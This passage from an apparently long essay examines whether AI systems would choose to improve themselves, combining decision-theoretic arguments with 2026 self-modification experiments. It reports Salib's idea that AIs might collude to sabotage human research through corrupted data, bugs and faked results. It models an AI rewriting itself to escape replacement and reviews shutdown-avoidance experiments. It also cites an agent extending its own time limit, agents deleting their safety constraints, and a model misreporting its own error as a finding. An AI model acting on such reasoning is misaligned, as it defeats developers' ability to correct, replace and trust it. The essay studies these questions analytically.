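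The paperclip AI will still switch on AIs that specialise in research, since they also lack the strength to take anything from it. Those AIs have the same reason to avoid creating one that specialises in power. In this model, then, AIs improve their knowledge and production methods and give up only the ability to take things by force. They have to get their resources through voluntary trade, so they can't make people worse off.

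The paperclip AI might try to program the specialist to hand over its winnings and shut down. Gans doubts that this would work because the specialist, like Bostrom's paperclip counter that never stops checking, could never be certain that its job was finished. It would therefore stay on and keep gathering power. He takes more seriously the objection that a single AI might be able to learn how to gain power while remaining committed to its original goal. That AI would have no independent specialist to fear, so it would take everything, as in the first result. Gans says he can't settle in his paper whether such an AI is possible. Salib considers the model's assumptions too contestable and thinks his own argument doesn't need them.

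The model also assumes that the loss is certain, which matters a great deal. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 100 paperclips by trading, or a million if it switched on a power specialist that then handed over what it had taken. If the chance of that handover were even one in a thousand, switching the specialist on would yield an expected 1,000 paperclips, ten times as many as trading.

### How much risk is worth taking

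A system that can't rule out a change in its goals has to compare the risk with the gain. Suppose it expects to achieve an outcome worth 0.5 by its own goals, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. It could rewrite its core and achieve 0.9, but with probability *q* it will come out with goals that lead to an outcome it now values at 0. The rewrite is worth (1 − *q*) × 0.9, which is more than 0.5 only if

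*q* < 1 − 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

So this system should accept a risk of 40%, which most people would think reckless. The most risk a system should accept depends on how well it is already doing and how bad the changed goals would be.

| Present prospects | Value if the goals survive | Value if the goals change | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 11% |
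| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −1 | 21% |

The book lover that might become a book burner belongs in the last row. A system whose successor would still do some of what it wants belongs in the row above. Salib's six orders leave out these differences, because in them a system has either solved alignment or hasn't. A real system could improve itself without having solved alignment, as long as it thought the risk was below its limit.

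An ambitious system can have reason to accept a very high risk of changed goals. An AI that can make 100 paperclips now, and a million after a successful rewrite, should accept any risk below 99.99% if it values every paperclip equally. This poses a problem for Salib's argument, since a paperclip maximiser is his main example of a system that would hold back.

His argument still partly holds, because the system might be able to wait. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of eventually finding a safe way to make the million paperclips, waiting has an expected value of about 900,000 paperclips, and it should accept a risk of no more than about 10% now. Pausing therefore makes sense for a system that expects to survive long enough to solve alignment, but much less sense if it expects its developers to switch it off next month.

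Small risks also add up over a series of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 5% chance of changing the system's goals, the goals have about a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Everitt and others showed that a perfect optimiser keeps its goals if it foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. A later paper, *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), concludes from a formal analysis that an imperfect optimiser's alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, so a system could lose goals it wants to keep. Incomplete knowledge alone doesn't cause this deterioration.

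The comparison so far has been between a rewrite and doing nothing, but a system usually has other options. Suppose the system that expects 0.5 could instead add hardware, which would raise its result to 0.6 with only a 1% chance of changing its goals. Adding hardware is then worth 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. At *q* = 0.4, the rewrite is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is better than doing nothing but worse than adding hardware. Once the system has the hardware, it also has more to lose from a rewrite. It now expects 0.6, so at a 40% risk of changed goals, even a rewrite that would be worth 1 if its goals survived would be no better than doing nothing.

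### Improvements that leave the goals alone

The main trouble with the claim that AI will not want to improve itself is that many kinds of improvement involve little risk of goal change. Wei Dai and other readers raised this objection to a shorter version of Salib's paper, which he posted on the AI Alignment Forum. A system can build a better model of the world, move to faster processors, run more copies of itself, or train tools that do one job and have no wider goals. None of these puts a new mind in charge. One reader remarked that people improve themselves all the time, through medication and practice for example, and mostly aren't afraid of becoming someone else.

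Salib's paper considers both copies and hardware. Exact copies share the original's learned goals, but he points out that those goals may refer to the system itself. If each of a million copies wants to make paperclips itself, the copies are rivals. He expects such goals to be the default because training has to reward a system for what it does, rather than for what happens anywhere in the world. This seems too quick. A system that trained alone would have earned the same reward whether it learned to value "paperclips I make" or "paperclips that exist", so its training doesn't settle which it values. Salib makes the same point himself with his example of keys and chests. Even if the copies were rivals, a cautious system could limit them, as another reader suggested, by deleting each one after its task and not letting any copy itself.

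Salib calls hardware improvement relatively limited and low-risk, but thinks the system might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He also follows Bostrom in suggesting that a very large increase in speed could change what a system cares about. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find the outside world almost frozen, and would probably start to prefer different activities. That may be right about a millionfold speed-up, but it's hard to see why it should worry a system that wants to rent twice as many processors, which doesn't require building a factory either.

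In his replies on the forum, Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but warned that it is hard to be certain which. He added that the safer kinds are probably less likely to transform what a system can do, and that they aren't the kinds of AI improvement people usually worry about. So for the improvements that matter, he argued, an AI considering a successor is still in the same position as a human developer. He suggested that the essay should perhaps define self-improvement as improvement that could plausibly lead to unplanned changes in a system's goals.

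With that definition, the title is much easier to defend but makes a weaker claim. An AI that won't risk its goals might still seek data, processors, efficient code and specialised tools, which make up most of what Omohundro expected it to want. These safer improvements are not obviously minor. The thousandfold speed-up that Hall estimated needed no change to the software. At that speed, an AI could do a year's thinking in nine hours, which would be a serious matter for anyone with different goals, even if the AI's own goals stayed the same.

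The safer improvements may also make the riskier ones more worthwhile. A system with more computing power can test a rewrite for longer, and one with better tools for reading neural networks can check whether its goals have survived. If this reduces *q* from 0.4 to 0.05, the same rewrite is worth 0.855. Commenting on *AGI systems & humans*, Turchin expects AIs to choose slower methods of this sort, such as learning and adding hardware, over creating new versions of themselves. He infers that they would gain power more gradually, and so have less reason to turn against people early and more reason to do so later, once society depended on them.

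### Systems that would go ahead anyway

Some systems may not care whether their goals change. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* compares this to people's attitudes to "wireheading", or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, which some people find horrifying and others think would be great. If AIs vary as much, the cautious ones won't determine how soon a stronger successor is built, because a single system that doesn't care could build one. If a hundred systems were able to do so, and each had an independent 1% chance of not caring what the successor wants, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them didn't care.

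Developers might build such systems on purpose, because an AI that guards its goals will also resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to stop its developers from updating them. Roughly, the agent acts as if its goal will persist regardless of any update, so it gains nothing by blocking one. An agent with no interest in preserving its goals would also lack Salib's reason for avoiding self-improvement. But the method also lets developers build an agent that accepts only updates that arrive through designated channels. Such an agent might let its developers change its goals and still be wary of changing them by accident.

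Rivals can push even a cautious system into improving itself. Conitzer analyses a game between two players who each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. He has companies or countries in mind, but the players could also be two AIs whose successors would endanger them both. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and each process does expected damage *r* to both players.

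If the damage from two processes adds up, a player who starts one gains 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. At *r* = 3/4 this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players should start, but each then ends up with 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. At *r* = 3/2 a player who starts is worse off for it, so neither should.

The game changes if one process is enough to do all the damage. At *r* = 3/2, starting alone still gives −1/2, which is worse than the 0 both players get if neither starts. But a player who holds back while the other starts gets −3/2, and could get −1/2 by starting too. Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other gains no safety by going without. Each system's caution then depends on what it expects the other to do.

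Salib thinks AIs could handle this better than people do. They might show each other their code, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could infer what the copy will do. The first systems able to improve themselves would also be a small group. He suggests that they might even cooperate to stop humans from building better AI, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and faking results to mislead researchers. They would have an extra reason to do so, since people tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He presents this as a way that AIs might save people from themselves, though developers would reasonably regard it as sabotage. Sharing code may also not work, as Salib partly concedes in a footnote. Reading another AI's intentions from its code may require the same understanding of neural networks whose absence made these AIs cautious in the first place.

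The threat of replacement can also make a system less cautious. Suppose the developers of the system with prospects of 0.5 have an 80% chance of soon replacing it with a model whose goals it values at 0. Its prospects then fall to 0.1. If rewriting itself would let it escape replacement, it should now accept a risk of changed goals of up to 89%. And developers can always tell a system to work on its successor, or do the work without it.

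In a competitive world, a system may even change its goals deliberately. Omohundro noted that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even at some loss to itself, if showing this to an enemy would deter an attack. Miller and colleagues develop the idea with a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice for being nice. Suppose the AI gains 10 if she is nice and loses 3 if it gives her the reward. Once she has been nice, the AI does better by keeping the reward. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that breaking a promise is painful, she can trust it, and it gains 7 as measured by its old goals. This works only if other agents matter to the AI and can see at least part of its goals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI with no serious rivals to keep its goals, one with a few powerful rivals to make some changes, and one in an extremely competitive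 world to give up nearly everything it originally wanted in order to survive.

### Trusting a smarter successor

A system that wanted both to improve and to keep its goals would need a good reason to trust a mind better than its own. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the same problem as staying true to one's own goals over time, and compares it to royal succession. A successor is only worth building if it is more capable than the original, but that also means the original can't check everything the successor will do.

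*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recounts that researchers have studied this problem under two names, Vingean reflection and tiling agents. Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent too clever to predict in detail. A beginner who could predict a grandmaster's every move would play just as well as the grandmaster. Most beginners can't, but they can be fairly sure that the grandmaster will win. A system needs similar general confidence that its successor will serve its goals. Researchers working on tiling agents look for designs that would approve a successor of the same design, which would approve another in turn, like identical tiles covering a floor.

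Proof is the obvious basis for such confidence, and the Gödel machine requires it for every rewrite. But the successor will do its own reasoning later, so the original has to trust proofs it hasn't seen. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true. The original can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but if every generation does the same, each will be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013, and later work found partial solutions for idealised agents.

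A successor might also stop using the concepts that its predecessor's goals depend on. Conitzer, writing about people and AI, compares the problem to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog has preferences, and its owner may want to respect them, but the dog can't understand the question well enough to give a useful answer. An AI that wanted to bend metal might likewise be unable to tell whether its successor's plans still counted as bending metal.

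None of this work yet shows how a system built on a language model could keep its goals through many rounds of revision, particularly when the revisions also change how the next successor is selected. *AGI systems & humans* considers whether an AI stuck on this problem might offer to work on it with people, and concludes that the plan is probably terrible. The AI would probably solve its own version of the problem first, and its reluctance to modify itself might have been one of the main limits on its power.

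## What current AI systems do when they can modify themselves

Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about machines that nobody could yet build. Researchers can now observe what a language model does when it has the tools to rewrite its own instructions and code, or even retrain itself. They have learned a good deal from these experiments about how well models improve themselves, but much less about whether a model has its own reason to improve, because in nearly all of them the model is told to improve itself at the start.

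A model can generate text about wanting to be more capable, improve itself because someone told it to, or improve itself without being told. Only the last would be direct evidence of a motive to self-improve, and researchers have studied it least.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov's November 2026 study is the most useful here because it varies what the models are told. Each run starts with an empty system prompt, called level 0. The model drafts a prompt, tests it in conversations with a copy of itself, and writes down what it found. It can then discard the draft, commit it as the next level, or declare that no further change would help, which ends the run. Most runs have a limit of 20 levels.

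In improvement mode, the instructions told the model to create "a better version of yourself" and left it to decide what "better" meant. In happiness mode, they told it to make itself, not the user, happier. In freedom mode, they told it that it had no assigned goal and that nobody was asking it to improve. The instructions in every mode allowed the model to stop. Stroganov ran each of six models three times in each mode, for 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations in total. The table shows how many runs the model chose to end.

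| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All models | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 |

All 18 runs with the two Claude models stopped, 14 of them within three levels. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue to level 101, and it still hadn't stopped. The study's main conclusion is that stopping depended more on the model than on the mode.

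That is true of the six models together, but in large part because two of them always stopped. The other four ended 9 of 12 freedom runs, 3 of 12 happiness runs and 1 of 12 improvement runs, so for them the instructions mattered at least as much as the model. They were much more likely to stop when they weren't told to improve, which suggests that they had no strong reason of their own to keep improving.

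Each model had only three runs in each mode, so one different result would change its rate in that mode by 33 percentage points, which is why Stroganov calls the study exploratory. Grok-4's improvement runs ended at level 18 or 19 because they reached a technical limit on text length, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped later. Each company also gives its models hidden default behaviour, which may explain some of the differences between the models. The contrast between the Claude models and GPT-4o is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the exact percentages aren't reliable.

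In all 18 freedom runs, the model wrote at least one new prompt, even though it could have declined at once. This is not clear evidence of unrequested self-improvement, because the set-up encouraged it. The instructions listed things the model might like to try, including changing its prompt in interesting ways, and the tools were of little use for anything else.

The models mostly wrote what their developers would have wanted. On average, 91% of the prompts in a freedom run mentioned helpfulness, 67% curiosity and 63% honesty. Stroganov searched all 134 prompts for words about domination, deception and power-seeking and found none. A word search would miss a model that had such aims but didn't write them down. But when Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without having them rewrite their prompts, each model's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to any other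 model's. The runs therefore seem to have brought out values the models had already learned in training.

The study also couldn't show which shortage a model would try to fix, because the models could change only a short text. They couldn't look for data, rent processors or rewrite code, which are the improvements most of the theory is about.

### Changes that improved nothing

A model can modify itself many times without getting any better. To check for this, Stroganov sampled the changes from improvement mode and had the model answer one of its own test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

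| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o could not detect any difference from its own changes. At level 50 it replaced words such as "Enhanced" and "Innovative" with "Unbounded" and "Pioneering" and kept the same eight sections, but described the result as a significant improvement. Grok-4 added "health literacy" to a list and called it "a genuine step forward". GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and its answers got worse more often than they got better.

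Even the Claude models got most of their improvement from the first prompt they wrote. Across the five models, a first self-written prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Each model judged its own results, so these figures measure only whether it could see an improvement, and an outside expert might not agree.

Persistence is poor evidence of a motive to improve. GPT-4o kept going longest but achieved no improvement. A system that wanted better results would have a reason to check whether it was getting them, and Claude Opus came closest to doing so. In several runs it wrote, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" It held about 14 test conversations per level, compared with fewer than 3 for GPT-4o, and rejected 63 of its 88 drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 9 of 252.

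This resembles the rule from the theory of metareasoning that a system stops once it expects no further benefit. But Opus may have stopped for a simpler reason, such as a trained preference for short prompts. Stroganov can't tell which explanation is correct. Stroganov also discloses that Claude helped write the paper.

The runs are slightly relevant to Salib's argument that a system would fear changing its goals. Stroganov tracked the words for four values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and acknowledging uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these values appeared in one prompt and was missing from a later one. One Claude Sonnet happiness run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A system trying to protect every stated value would be unlikely to do this. Still, whatever goals a model has probably lie mostly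 in its parameters, which none of these models could change, so editing their prompts may have posed little risk to those goals.

### Gains and losses when a system can retrain itself

Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Env*, let a system change its parameters as well as its instructions. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, in a very simple harness, or scaffold. The system could rewrite the harness, train the model, or do both, in up to ten rounds of three hours each. Each new version then took over the work of improving the system. A separate controller checked that each new version would run, but not whether it was better.

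In the most open run, Qu and colleagues told the system to improve its capabilities and choose the direction for itself. In other runs, they gave it the broad goal of improving its reasoning, knowledge, or use of computer tools. The system didn't know which tests they would use at the end. The four tests were GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions), AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 practical computer tasks), and a set of 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA.

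| Goal of the run | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Each run with a broad goal improved on at least one test of that goal. But every run also got worse at something, despite instructions to preserve the system's other abilities.

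The knowledge run is the best example of one version building on another. The system first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, raising the score to 88%. Meanwhile, its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 65% to 53%, or 24 fewer correct answers.

The mathematics scores don't fit the explanation that the system gave up reasoning to gain knowledge. Competition problems need a lot of reasoning and few facts, and the system solved four more of them than before. GPQA questions also require specialist knowledge, which the run was supposed to improve. The training may not have caused the drop in the GPQA score either. Qu and colleagues gave the same goal to GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model that worked on the Qwen system from outside. Sol changed only the harness, and the GPQA score still fell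 to 57% while the SimpleQA score rose to 87%.

The results fit a general pattern in which a system improves at what it is working on and damages abilities it isn't checking. This system seems not to have detected those losses. A reasoning system with the goal of being good at many things would count them against the change, as Omohundro's robot would if it played both chess and checkers.

These figures come from one run per goal, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Qu and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages over three attempts at each problem, but every score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be unlikely for such averages. The scores may be based on fewer attempts than described.

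In another set of runs, Qu and colleagues named the test and let the system check its score. This helped with Terminal-Bench, where it reached 18%. But in the run that targeted SimpleQA, the system's score on that test fell from 82% to 66%. Telling the system which score to improve and letting it measure that score didn't ensure an improvement.

Of the 12 runs with an open or broad goal, including those in which a stronger model did the work, only two trained the model. This fits the expectation that a system will start with whatever is quickest to change. As Ren and colleagues point out, changes to a scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than changes to a model. The result doesn't show whether the systems lacked information more than raw power, because a scaffold can affect both.

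The models also differed greatly in how long they worked. In these runs, the Qwen system used between 25 and 29 of its 30 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol took just over one hour, and GPT-6 Astra took between four and seven. The two stronger models were improving another system, so their early finish isn't evidence of how much they would want to improve themselves. All of the runs, including the one with an open goal, began with an order to improve, so they can't show whether a system would have started without being told to. The open goal can show what a system chooses to work on once it has to improve something.

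### Self-improvement without a score

Most self-improving agents keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes that score. Its agent receives an editable copy of its own code and records of two earlier editing sessions, including the failed attempts. It makes and tests a change, and the changed agent carries out the next session. Two lines of agents run in parallel for ten generations, and each can read the other's latest record. The underlying model stays the same.

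Yang and colleagues tested the agents only after the search ended. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the success rate of the better of the two final agents rose from 44% to 55% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and from 65% to 73% with DeepSeek's V4 models. The average of the two lines also rose on the other two benchmarks, which test software repair, although one DeepSeek agent got slightly worse on one of them. The whole DeepSeek search cost $4.03.

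The records seem to have helped, since average success on 120 repair tasks was two to three percentage points lower without them. That is a difference of only about three tasks, and Yang and colleagues say further work should check how consistent the gains are across separate searches.

The "reward-free" method removes the score as a way of guiding the agents, but it still tells them what to do. The GPT version's instructions began, "Produce an executable agent with greater ability to improve agents, including itself." The name therefore doesn't mean that the agents improved for reasons of their own.

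The agents did choose their own means, some of which were useful only for further self-improvement. The GPT agents built a tool for reading the long records of earlier sessions and refined it over several generations, but never used it on any of the 269 test tasks. Nobody had specifically asked for this tool. Building it was an instrumental goal for agents that had been told to get better at improving agents.

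*Hyperagents* (2026) reports something similar in a system that rewrites its own code, including the part that produces later rewrites. The system developed new ways of improving itself "without any explicit instruction", and the paper suggests that capable systems may do this spontaneously when they can modify their code. That is a fair account of how a system might improve itself, but this system's whole purpose was self-improvement, so the result is not evidence that a system built for another purpose would try to improve itself.

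### Whether models notice what they lack

A shortcoming gives a system a reason to improve only if the system knows about it. Recognizing a shortcoming takes what Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, call metacognitive knowledge, an agent's understanding of what it can do, what a task requires and which ways of learning work. For most of the self-improving agents they examined, people supplied this understanding by choosing the tasks, the training method and the measure of success.

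Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, was a partial exception. It kept track of its skills and chose new ones to learn, and it did better this way than with a curriculum designed by experts. It couldn't change its method of learning, though, and Liu and van der Schaar knew of few systems, if any, that could. The newer agents that edit their own improvement tools can partly do so.

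Liu and van der Schaar collected mixed evidence on language models' self-knowledge. The models can sort mathematics problems by the skills they require and pick out training tasks that will help them. But they also invent facts, misjudge whether they can do a task, and make mistakes about which tools they have. People misjudge their own abilities too, so it is unreasonable to expect perfect self-knowledge from a model.

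The 2026 experiments suggest that models are better at noticing faults that leave a visible trace, such as missing text. In the DeepSeek search, one agent built a search tool that shortened long lines of text by cutting out the middle, which sometimes hid the text it was looking for. An agent in the other line of agents saw this in the records and repaired the tool. The first line then reproduced the fault, adopted the repair and checked that it worked.

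A fall in quality is harder to detect. Stroganov searched 631 notes the models wrote in improvement mode to explain and evaluate their changes, and found none that considered whether a test result might be due to chance. No model repeated a test to check. GPT-5.1 made its answers worse and carried on, and the Qwen system lost 12 points on science questions despite instructions to avoid such a loss.

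Models make the same kind of mistake in ordinary research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models real work from the research group Epoch AI. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, even though the results contained clear evidence of a mistake in its own set-up.

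A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference matters more for motive than the low marks do, because a system that can't recognise better work won't detect that it could gain from improving itself.

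The earlier example of a system with N tasks left shows how much difference this can make. The system could give up 10 tasks to raise its success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, which was worthwhile if it had more than 60 tasks left. If it wrongly believes that its current rate is 0.58, it will calculate that it needs more than 300. With 100 tasks left, it would therefore reject an improvement that would help it complete more tasks.

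Overconfidence about upgrades strengthens a model's motive to keep modifying itself. GPT-4o judged each new prompt to be a significant advance, so it had a reason to go on making changes that achieved nothing. Current models are also overconfident about their present work, which weakens the motive.

Ren and colleagues explain that Eurisko, a 1980s program that could change its own rules of thumb, relied heavily on its user to interpret its results and discard unproductive rules. Today's agents can do much more of this work themselves, but they do it best when a program can check the result.

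### What models say they want

Asking a model what it wants is the easiest test and the least informative. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of questions about other models' behaviour, including whether they wanted power or resources. Larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, but they were also more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. If a model tends to give people the answer they seem to expect, its statement that it wants more power may reflect the question more than any goal. The models tested are also long out of date.

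Developers now report some of their models' stated preferences in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes interviews in which the model named its lack of lasting memory as a concern. Lasting memory would make the model more capable, so this is at least a stated wish for a form of self-improvement. But the concern was about continuity between conversations, not about doing its work better, so it wasn't necessarily a wish to become more capable.

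Models' statements about improvement can also have little to do with their behavior. In Stroganov's study, GPT-4o wrote about growth as one of its values in noticeably more runs than any other model, and it was the model whose changes had no detectable effect. In one of the happiness runs, GPT-5.1 revised itself 20 times and ended with a prompt that included the line "You are not here to optimize yourself".

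Reassuring statements of this kind don't mean much either. A model that says it has no wish to improve might still look for a faster method during a difficult task, because the task would give it a reason to. The motive Omohundro described doesn't require the system to have any opinion about self-improvement.

### What models do unasked

Models take intermediate steps towards a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, in a simple grid maze. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in all 100 attempts. Getting the key was an instrumental goal, since the key was useful only for opening the door.

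Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, where two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of attempts. So a model may go after something that is usually helpful even when it currently isn't. An AI that acquired processors it didn't need might be doing the same, and we couldn't tell just from the acquisition whether the AI had reasoned that the processors would serve its goal.

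Tests of larger models have mostly concerned self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which models from several companies sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. Clear instructions to accept shutdown reduced this behaviour but did not always end it. The researchers had designed the situations to provoke it, in some cases by removing every harmless way for the model to achieve its goal. Anthropic had not seen the behaviour that its own experiment produced in real use of its models.

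These results support the idea that a model may pursue a convergent instrumental goal that nobody gave it. Chin attributes them to the combination of a goal, the available tools and an awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct. Self-improvement is a harder case. Shutdown is an immediate obstacle because it ends the task, whereas an upgrade takes time now for a later benefit. The model also has to think of upgrading without a visible problem to prompt it, so a system could resist shutdown and never consider improving itself.

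One small example does involve computing power. In August 2024, Sakana AI reported that when an experiment took too long, its automated research system, the AI Scientist, tried to extend its own time limit instead of making its code faster. Nobody had asked it to, and more time would have helped it finish. But a programmer might also respond to a time-out message by changing the setting, without any wider plan to become more capable. The agents mentioned earlier that deleted their safety constraints to run faster are a more serious case, but they were already part of an experiment in rewriting their own code.

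None of these studies gives a model an ordinary job with self-improvement tools available but unmentioned. Such a test would also need to vary how much the model could gain by improving itself. Using the figures from the earlier example, a model with 100 tasks should improve itself first, while one with 40 should just do the tasks. If a model improved itself unprompted in the first case but not the second, that would be good evidence that it was considering whether the improvement would serve its goal. If it did so equally often in both, it would be behaving more like the model that picked up the useless key.
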